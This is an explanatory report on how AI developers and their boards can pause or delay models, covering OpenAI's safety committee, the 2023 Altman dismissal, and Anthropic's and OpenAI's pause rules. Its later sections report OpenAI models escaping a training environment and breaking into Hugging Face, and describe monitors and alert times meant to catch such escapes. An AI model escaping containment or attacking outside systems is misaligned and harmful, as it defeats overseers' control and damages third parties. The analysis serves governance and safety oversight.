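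The overlap also weakens the Foundation's strongest threat, which is to remove OpenAI Group's directors. If those directors defied the SSC, nine of the eleven members of the Foundation's board would be voting on whether to remove themselves or their colleagues. With everyone present, Kolter and Christiano would need four of those nine for a majority. The SSC may have the same problem, because directors of OpenAI Group hold three of its five votes if D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are all still members.

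Kolter testified at a trial in May 2026 that the SSC had formally requested delays to two models. A year earlier, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit. Kolter's testimony makes that look too strong, at least for the SSC, but Weissman's doubts about the rest of the board are harder to dismiss. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the for-profit was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

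To address divided loyalties, the agreements provide annual training for directors who sit on both boards, given by OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Training may help a conscientious director remember which role they are in, but it will have little effect on one who has already decided that a launch is good for everybody.

### The annual report and a stock market listing

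OpenAI Group has to publish a report at least once a year showing its progress toward the mission. None seems to have appeared by early December 2026, more than 13 months after the restructuring. The agreement doesn't set an exact date, so OpenAI might say the report isn't late. The agreement also doesn't require the report to mention the SSC. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include when the SSC used its authority and whether managers told it about the incidents before the Hugging Face attack. Without such details, Kolter's testimony in a lawsuit will remain the best public evidence of what the SSC has done.

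OpenAI may also sell shares to the public in 2027, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). A listing wouldn't automatically end the SSC's rights, because nothing in California's agreement expires when the company goes public. The Foundation would keep its control as long as it held the Class N shares.

But the Foundation's board can decide to give those shares up, and nine of its members are also directors of the company, which wants to attract investors. The Foundation would have to give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to a charter amendment that ended the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors. Bonta could use that time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and, if necessary, go to court. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm before any listing that both the Class N powers and the SSC's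 contractual rights will remain in force afterward. Another coalition of critics asked Bonta to revisit the whole agreement, in a press release from the Economic Security Project.

A listing could also weaken the Foundation more gradually. Each sale of new shares reduces its percentage of the company, which makes it easier for other shareholders to reach the two-thirds vote they need to remove a director. They could remove up to three of the nine directors in a year. Two-thirds is still hard to reach when thousands of investors hold the shares, so a few large funds would probably have to organise the vote.

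The listing might be outsiders' best chance of learning what the SSC can stop, because OpenAI would have to explain to investors who controls the company and what could delay its products. Anthropic's filing contained a good deal of previously unpublished information about its trust, and OpenAI's lawyers may find it difficult to describe the SSC's veto without describing the contract behind it.

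## What happened when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in 2023?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five days later he was returning to the job, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. This is the best-known test of whether a board's legal control over an AI company works when managers, staff and investors object.

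### Four votes out of six

In 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit oversaw the whole company. When it announced the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) called the nonprofit "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". The directors had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders, as Time pointed out, so investors had little legal basis for demanding that the board keep a chief executive they liked.

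Much of what the public now knows about the dismissal comes from a trial in 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued the company and Altman for abandoning its charitable purpose. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict didn't settle whether the board had been right about Altman, because the case was about OpenAI's turn towards profit.

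Musk's lawyers paid Schizer for his opinion, but WilmerHale, a law firm working for OpenAI, took a similar view of the board's powers after reviewing more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct had not obliged the board to remove him.

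Four of the board's six members removed Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University (Fortune, 2024). The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair, who opposed the decision.

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He said under oath that it hadn't been feasible until several directors left and most of the remaining ones were not obviously friendly with Altman. The board had always had the legal power to remove him, but for much of that time it probably lacked the votes.

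### What the directors said was wrong

The board announced, without giving examples, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job.

The directors later explained why they had removed Altman. Toner testified that there was no single cause, but "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). She also said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. McCauley said that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them. Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence and wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year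 gathering proof*, 2026). Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings and that he hadn't tried to deceive the board.

One allegation, made by Musk's lawyer, was that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. The lawyer asked Schizer to assume that this was true, and Schizer said that no board could accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But the evidence for the allegation was weak. Sutskever's memo discussed whether the model had to go before the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. He later said under oath that he had relied on what Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told him, and that he didn't know whether the model had gone through that review.

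WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. This is compatible with the directors' testimony, because their main complaint was that they couldn't rely on information from Altman, whatever the subject. McCauley connected this to safety by saying that the stakes were about to get much higher. OpenAI never published WilmerHale's full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, so outsiders can't check how the firm treated a complaint like the one about GPT-4 Turbo. The two directors who oversaw the review had also joined the board as part of Altman's return.

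### From dismissal to return

The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chair. It expected Brockman to stay at the company and report to her, but he quit the same day. Murati soon moved to rehire Altman, according to Fortune (2023). The board then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch.

Over the weekend the remaining directors also spoke to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic raised practical obstacles and that the talks ended very quickly.

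Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, proposed to hire Altman, Brockman and other employees into a new subsidiary. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged at the trial that he had offered up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, but denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. Venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff pressed for Altman's return. In an interview covered by Fortune (2023), Toner accused OpenAI of using an "intimidation tactic" on her.

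At one meeting, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalls Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission, a view he disagreed with. By Monday he was saying publicly that he "deeply regrets" his part in the dismissal and was threatening to quit (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023). He also signed a letter supporting Altman's reinstatement.

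On November 21 the board agreed to take Altman and Brockman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft got a non-voting observer, according to messages to staff from Altman and Taylor. In return for the old board's agreement, Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats at first, and the new board commissioned the outside review.

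### The case that legal control fails when people can leave

During these five days, the board arguably had legal control of OpenAI but not of the people and money that made it valuable. The directors could appoint any chief executive they liked, but they couldn't make researchers work for that person or make investors put in more money. Microsoft's offer made leaving much easier because employees could have kept their colleagues and their boss. Employees also owned equity in a company worth more than $80 billion, and the dismissal looked likely to wipe out much of that equity's value.

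Sutskever's change of mind is probably the best evidence for this reading. He had already wanted Altman gone for a year, and still thought in 2026 that Altman's conduct had been bad for the company's goals, but he supported Altman's return to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. He also had a large financial stake, worth about $5 billion by November 2025, though he said he hadn't worried about losing it. If that is true, the threat of a mass departure was enough to change the position of a director who agreed with the dismissal.

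The threat worked, and no one who left stayed away for long. When Altman returned, he told staff that OpenAI hadn't lost a single employee or customer, and thanked three senior researchers for rejoining.

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard professor who studies corporate governance, concluded soon afterwards that unusual company structures struggle to contain the profit motive. According to Board Agenda's account of his article, he thinks a watertight design may be possible but that no corporate planner has found one. Toner and McCauley went further in The Economist in 2024, arguing that the pressure of huge profits will eventually make self-regulation unenforceable and that governments must play an active role. They know more about this than almost anyone, but they also have a reason to prefer an explanation in which no board could have succeeded.

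### The case that this board handled it badly

The other reading is that the directors lost because they were unprepared. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, advance notice to important stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. The directors thought removing him would ease the company's management problems and did not expect it to destabilise OpenAI. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

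The inquiry had obvious gaps. In his memo, Sutskever suggested people the directors might want to talk to, but he couldn't recall discussing with the other directors whether to talk to them. He passed on some claims he had heard only from Murati, and later said that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

Choosing Murati as interim chief executive may have been the board's most damaging mistake. She had supplied most of the screenshots in the memo, and in 2026 she testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos". But she also wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She feared the company was about to fall apart. The board seems to have assumed that someone who shared its complaints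 about Altman would also support removing him. If Murati had told employees in 2023 what she told the court in 2026, fewer of them might have rallied to Altman.

The directors also gave employees very little reason to take their side. They could have said that they had learned about ChatGPT from social media, which would have been embarrassing for OpenAI but easy to understand. Instead, they gave staff one vague sentence to explain the removal of a popular chief executive. Nadella called the episode "sort of amateur city" in testimony quoted by Windows Central's *It was sort of amateur city*. He was not a neutral judge, but the review's findings are consistent with his criticism.

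Sutskever sent his memo only to the independent directors, by disappearing email, because he believed Altman would make the discussions "disappear" if he found out about them. If the board had moved more slowly, warned Microsoft and given Altman a hearing, the process might have ended before a vote. But the board could have kept its plans from Altman and still prepared a better explanation and found an interim chief executive who supported the decision.

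Both readings seem partly right. The board was poorly prepared, so its position collapsed within days, and its mistakes did so much damage because employees could easily leave. A better-run board could probably have held out longer and got better terms. It is much less clear that it could have kept Altman out, because Microsoft's offer would still have been there however well the board explained its decision.

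### An executive's removal is not a pause

The case is only indirect evidence about pause powers, because the board removed an executive but did not order OpenAI to stop training a model or hold back a release. In its announcement, the board put Murati, who already led research, product and safety, in charge of continuing the company's work.

A pause would disrupt employees less than the dismissal did. Their chief executive would stay, so they would have no departing leader to follow to Microsoft, and a delay of a month or two might hardly affect their equity. A long halt to the company's most profitable work could provoke the same threats to quit, but the events of November 2023 don't show how long or costly that halt would have to be. Because employees were defending Altman, their threats also don't show that they would defend a dangerous release. Some of them might well support a delay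 if they saw alarming test results.

The case helps show what could happen if a chief executive refused to obey a halt. A board's last resort is to dismiss that person, and the industry now knows that a dismissal can fail. The threat of dismissal is therefore less useful than it was before OpenAI's board tried it. The directors elected by Anthropic's trust would depend on the same threat.

A board can also lose the chance to halt a release if the company doesn't tell it beforehand. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without communicating with the board.

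### The December 2023 rule

On December 18, less than a month after Altman's return, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, the board could hold back a model even if management had judged it safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023).

The rule probably gave the board little new legal authority, because the nonprofit already governed everything OpenAI did. But it gave the directors an option between accepting a release and dismissing the chief executive. It also made refusal an expected part of the release process, so a director who voted to refuse would look less like they were attempting a coup. However, the rule was part of OpenAI's own guidelines, which OpenAI could rewrite, and it didn't stop Microsoft from hiring the staff. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which OpenAI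 set up the following year, has since taken over the power to halt releases.

In March 2024, after the WilmerHale review, Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors. OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and opened an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline addresses a problem from 2023, when the directors depended heavily on one colleague's memo. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried the directors who replaced the old board lacked "the same kind of safety experience". Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, joined the board only later in 2024.

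## What triggers a pause, how long may it last and who ends it?

In December 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave the company's board a say over releases and set a level of danger at which the company would stop developing a model. Anthropic had published a similar rule three months earlier. Both companies have since rewritten their rules. At both companies, managers normally decide when to stop and restart development. No published charter, bylaw, trust agreement or policy appears to limit how long a pause ordered by an ethics board can last.

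### How a threshold becomes a duty to stop

A capability threshold can trigger a pause only after the company tests a model and decides that it has reached the threshold. The company promises not to release such a model, or not to develop it further, without the safeguards that its safety framework requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies that had published such frameworks.

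Suppose the threshold is the ability to help a beginner make a known biological weapon, and the required safeguards are filters on the model's answers and strong protection against theft. A company can continue without a pause if it has both ready when its model reaches the threshold, and otherwise has to wait until it does. The duty to stop therefore works largely as a deadline for building the safeguards, and a framework could be working well even if it never caused a pause.

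A lot depends on what the company must do when its tests are inconclusive. It can carry on if it has to stop only once the tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, but not if it has to stop until it can rule that out.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the last. It required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its ability to follow the safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The commitment also covered deployment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The pause was to last until the safeguards were ready, however long that took.

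The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy kept the promise that the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". It also required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, instead of relying on tests chosen in advance.

In other ways the policy became easier to satisfy. A threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help became a "checkpoint", which led to more testing but no longer automatically to stronger safeguards. Anthropic also lengthened the gap between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying this would allow better tests. Anthropic (2026) lists a May 2025 footnote change that meant one of its security standards no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. The promise to pause remained,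 but these changes probably made Anthropic less likely to have to keep it.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below a threshold for automating AI research. It added that it was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence that the model had reached the threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, the company dropped its promise to pause.

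Version 3.0 of the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations describe what it would take to keep catastrophic risks reliably low, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

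In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Thezvi asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

Anthropic's argument is partly reasonable, because a six-month pause achieves little if several rivals spend those months releasing equally capable models with worse safeguards. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 as well, and a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before anyone had tested it. The best defence of the decision is probably that Anthropic no longer expected to keep the promise, and that it was better to admit this in advance than during a crisis.

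### The delays Anthropic still promises

Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to a delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk. But the commitment holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The delay could therefore end because a rival has caught up, even if the model is no safer than before.

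A delay might also never begin. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If he is right, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a big enough lead, and any delay would probably last a few months at most.

In the second situation, every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safeguards, and Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. This commitment does not apply if even one competitor with such a model lacks strong safeguards.

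Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They ordinarily tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) afterwards. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the risks that other companies' models already create, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months.

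This gives the trust something close to a veto, which it otherwise lacks, but there are several ways around it. The same two people whose decision the trust would review will presumably judge whether the argument about rivals plays a "major role". Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model, so the trust might vote on a model that customers have already used for weeks. The board also only has to consult the trust before changing the policy.

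Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. One revision clarified that it may still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Any company has that freedom, but Anthropic also had a duty to pause until it gave that up in February. Another revision requires regular briefings for the trust, so the trustees should depend less on knowing what to ask. It also lets them approve the choice of outside reviewers for Risk Reports. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic asks those reviewers to comment within 30 days.

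Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. A reply by thezvi, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei expects Anthropic to notice this and then stop. A promise that depends on what the company believes is much harder to check than the 2023 promise, which had published levels that employees and outsiders could compare with a model's test results. A more specific rule may be coming, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap includes a policy framework on the pace of AI development.

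### OpenAI's Critical level

Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI scored the risk that remained after it added safeguards. Only a model that scored "high" or below could "be developed further". If a model still scored "critical", OpenAI had to find better safeguards before continuing.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the High threshold in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical threshold, it also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. For example, a model is Critical for self-improvement if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and can sustain that speed for several months. OpenAI could confirm this only after months of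 such progress, so the framework also includes an earlier sign, which is an AI that surpasses human research scientists.

At the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has decided what the safeguards should be, which could take an afternoon, even though building and testing them might take months. But another part of the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so OpenAI couldn't properly restart with only a list of planned safeguards.

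Ailabwatch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical models. Ailabwatch also wrote that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it didn't generally explain how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

The framework lets OpenAI's chief executive act without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group, which cannot "filibuster". OpenAI can also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then publicly acknowledge the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. These terms are stricter than Anthropic's, under which the promised delay ends altogether when a rival catches up.

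OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it had not done so before Astra, a model that might have reached that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Acting without confirmation was cautious, but the pause was narrower than the words "halt further development" suggest.

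The formal finding came in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1, four days after OpenAI restarted a large training run it had been holding back. By then it had put new safeguards in place, so the finding doesn't seem to have stopped anything further. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release two days later.

In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It doesn't seem to have published the new version by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, describes the company's current practice. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. It therefore stays at its current stage until somebody approves the next one, whether or not it has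 crossed a threshold. The post adds that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees them. OpenAI can change this practice more easily than it can change a published framework.

### The narrower rule in OpenAI's legal framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 has a weaker rule about stopping. If the remaining risk is too high, the model "is not deployed unless" OpenAI adds measures that reduce the risk enough. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve further development and internal use. This implies a riskier model might not get that approval, but the section on safety mitigations contains no instruction to halt development.

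The Frontier Governance Framework also covers smaller disasters. It counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

When OpenAI (2026) published the framework it wrote for SB 53, it said that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. California can fine OpenAI for breaking the SB 53 framework, but the explicit order to halt development is in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI kept training a Critical model without adequate safeguards, it would be breaking its own main policy, but California might have trouble showing that it had broken the law.

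### What ends a pause when there is no time limit

None of these documents sets a time limit on a pause. Anthropic's trust can't order a pause, so there is little reason for its rules to limit one. OpenAI's SSC can halt a release, but the public terms of its authority set no expiry date for a halt. The unpublished contract between the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI's for-profit company might contain one.

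A pause without a time limit lasts until whoever is responsible judges that the company has met the condition for ending it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive makes that judgment unless the board steps in. At Anthropic, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer make it. A board committee that ordered a pause can normally lift it, as can a full board with authority over the committee.

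A company can also end a pause by rewriting the condition. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises on changes to the Preparedness Framework and the chief executive decides, so the person bound by the rule can relax it unless the board objects.

Managers have set time limits on some delays they imposed themselves. In November 2026 Anthropic introduced a fixed 14-day wait before it uses newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. OpenAI's rule for Critical models instead requires a stop that lasts until the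 company has met a safety condition.

### A 30-day pause when the safeguards take 75 days

Suppose an ethics board can stop a training run for 30 days and renew the order once. It stops a run because the company can't yet detect whether the model is trying to break out of its test environment. Engineers estimate that a reliable monitor will take 75 days to build.

On day 30 the board votes to renew the pause. Its power to pause the run expires on day 60, so management can restart 15 days before the monitor is ready. The board has delayed the danger by two months but not prevented it, even though everyone knew from the first day that the safeguards would take longer than the pause.

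| Rule | If nobody acts | Who has to make the case | Time the run could continue without the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term of 30 days | Work resumes on day 30 | Nobody | 45 days |
| 30 days, renewable once | Work resumes on day 30 | Whoever wants to renew the pause; after day 60, no case is enough | 15 days |
| Stop until safety is shown | Work stays stopped | Whoever wants to restart | None, if the board judges the monitor correctly |

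The burden of proof matters most when the board is divided. Suppose four members are present on day 30 and split two against two. If the pause has a renewable term, the motion to renew fails and the run restarts. If the pause lasts until the board accepts that the work is safe, the motion to restart fails and the run stays stopped.

The rule also affects how hard management works on the monitor. If the run can restart on day 60 even without the monitor, management has less reason to hurry and even some reason to let the project slip. If the run can't restart until the monitor is ready, management will want it finished quickly but may also be tempted to present a weak monitor as a good one.

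The argument for a time limit is that a board is more likely to order a pause that will expire. A director who isn't sure about the danger might agree to 30 days but refuse a pause with no end date, especially if the training run is worth billions of dollars. Time limits also protect a company from a board that keeps raising its standards. This is a concern with AI because nobody can prove that a powerful model is completely safe, so a board that demanded proof would in effect ban the model.

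Allowing any number of renewals would solve the problem in the example. The board would vote on day 30 and day 60, and could lift the pause on day 75. But it would need a majority each time, while the company was losing money and managers were presumably lobbying the members. A single renewal is poorly suited to building safeguards because the engineering determines how long they take, and that may be longer than the renewal allows. A board limited to one renewal would do better to ask, before its first vote, how long the work will take, and to tell the company's directors immediately if the answer is more than 60 days.

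Management could wait the extra 15 days or restart only the parts of the run that don't need the monitor. The board of directors could also order a longer stop. If the engineers found a new problem on day 59, the ethics board might argue that this justified a new 30-day order. Whether it did would depend on how the rule was worded.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Under OpenAI's rule, staff should pause an activity if they can't clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes, even if they have no proof that anything is wrong.

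The 30-minute limit applies only to the doubt, not to the pause that follows, and OpenAI's August announcement of the rule doesn't name anyone who can end the pause. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something, so suspicious activity could continue for about an hour when the time for the alert is added to the period of doubt.

Pausing the models within an hour of their escape would probably have been fast enough to stop the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That was more than 30 hours before the models broke into Hugging Face. In September a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error.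 The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

It is easier to favour stopping when a stop causes little disruption. OpenAI might lose a few hours of work on one task to a false alarm, and the staff on call can accept that without asking a director. If doubt alone could stop the company's largest training run for months, managers would argue much harder over what counted as doubt.

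### How medicine stops a trial

Medical regulators sometimes stop very expensive work until they explicitly allow it to proceed. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. But the FDA can impose a clinical hold, for instance because the trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk. The company then can't start or resume the trial until the FDA tells it that the hold is over.

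Under federal drug regulations, a clinical hold has no maximum length, but the FDA must explain it in writing within 30 days of imposing it. Once the company has addressed every problem in that explanation, the FDA has 30 days to reply. If a hold on all of a drug's trials lasts a year, the agency can move the application to inactive status, but the trials still can't resume.

Under a rule like this, the training run in the example would stay stopped for the 75 days it takes to build the monitor. The company would then submit its evidence, and the board would have until day 105 to answer. The review might add up to 30 days to the pause, but the company would know from the start what it had to fix and how long it might wait for a decision. Drug companies also get more guidance than OpenAI's framework provided in 2025, when it required staff to halt a Critical model's development but didn't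 specify which safeguards would let them continue.

Like an ethics board at an AI company, an institutional review board often belongs to the institution whose research it reviews. It can suspend a study that breaks its requirements or is associated with unexpected serious harm to participants. It must promptly report the suspension and its reasons to the researcher, the institution and the government. Federal rules set no end date for the suspension. The institution's officials can't approve research that the board hasn't approved, so a hospital director can't overrule the board the way an AI company's chief executive can usually overrule an advisory council. The board must also re-review an approved drug trial at least once a year, and the research generally has to stop if the approval lapses.

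A pause can be partial. The FDA can put one study or one dose on hold and let the rest continue, and patients who are benefiting from a drug can sometimes keep taking it. In August, OpenAI similarly gave priority to safety and alignment research when it decided which paused work to move into its more secure systems first. That seems sensible for a long pause, because a company that also stops its safety research will take longer to meet the conditions for restarting.

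The comparison is weaker on competition. A drug company on clinical hold may lose ground to its rivals, but those rivals also need the FDA's permission for their trials. An AI company's ethics board can stop only its own company, and Anthropic gave this problem as its reason for dropping its promise to pause. WPXI reports that Amodei now wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Such a law would bind Anthropic's American rivals to a version of the rule that Anthropic was unwilling to keep alone.

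## When has AI work been halted, and who decided?

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit seems to be the only ethics board at a leading AI developer that has publicly acknowledged delaying a model. Its chair testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay. About a dozen other delays, pauses and withheld releases at OpenAI and Anthropic have become public since July 2025. Chief executives announced or defended three of these as their company's choice, and the US government prompted two. The companies don't seem to have said who decided the rest.

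Companies usually announce a halt by saying "we", which could mean that directors voted, the chief executive gave an order or the security staff on duty decided. Under both companies' published rules, managers normally make these decisions, so they are the most likely to have decided when the company names nobody. But a committee may have privately pressed them to halt the work, even when the chief executive later defended the halt in public.

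### The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested

Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" (quoted in Not For Private Gain). He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review of a model, which had also delayed the model. He said there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

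Six months earlier, in November 2025, the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one. He declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. The public learned about the delays because Musk sued over a different matter, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have added any details since.

The public doesn't know which two models Kolter meant, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted, and those details would show how strong the committee is. Holding back a flagship model for two months when managers badly wanted to launch it would be strong evidence of its power, while asking for an extra weekend and getting it would mostly show managers' courtesy. The lack of pushback is consistent with either case. "Requested" is also a mild word for a committee that can require a halt, although managers would find it hard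 to refuse a request from people who can veto the release.

The committee gained its authority over launches in September 2024, so both requests probably came between then and May 2026. Formal requests were fairly rare, since OpenAI released more than a dozen models in that time. The two requests can't include any of the pauses that OpenAI announced in the summer and autumn of 2026, because Kolter testified before then.

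The informal delays may be the more important part of his testimony. Suppose OpenAI plans to launch a model on Thursday, and on Monday the committee asks how the model behaves in tasks that last several days. If nobody has run that test, OpenAI delays the launch to run it. The committee hasn't vetoed anything or called the model unsafe, so managers can fix a problem before anyone has taken a public position on it. But managers can end the delay by answering the question. If the answer is worrying, the committee still has to decide whether to use its veto.

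### An open-weight model and Claude Mythos Preview

One of the two delays might have been to OpenAI's open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and run. In July 2025 Sam Altman postponed its release indefinitely for more safety tests, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*. He explained that OpenAI could not take the model back once it was out. A delay before release is therefore more valuable for an open-weight model than for ChatGPT, which OpenAI can withdraw.

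OpenAI had already postponed the model once. Aidan Clark, its vice-president for research, called the model phenomenal but said the team needed more time to perfect it, which sounds as much about quality as safety. OpenAI released the model on August 5, less than four weeks after Altman's announcement. Altman presented the delay as the company's choice. The SSC may have asked for it first, but no public evidence links the SSC to the delay.

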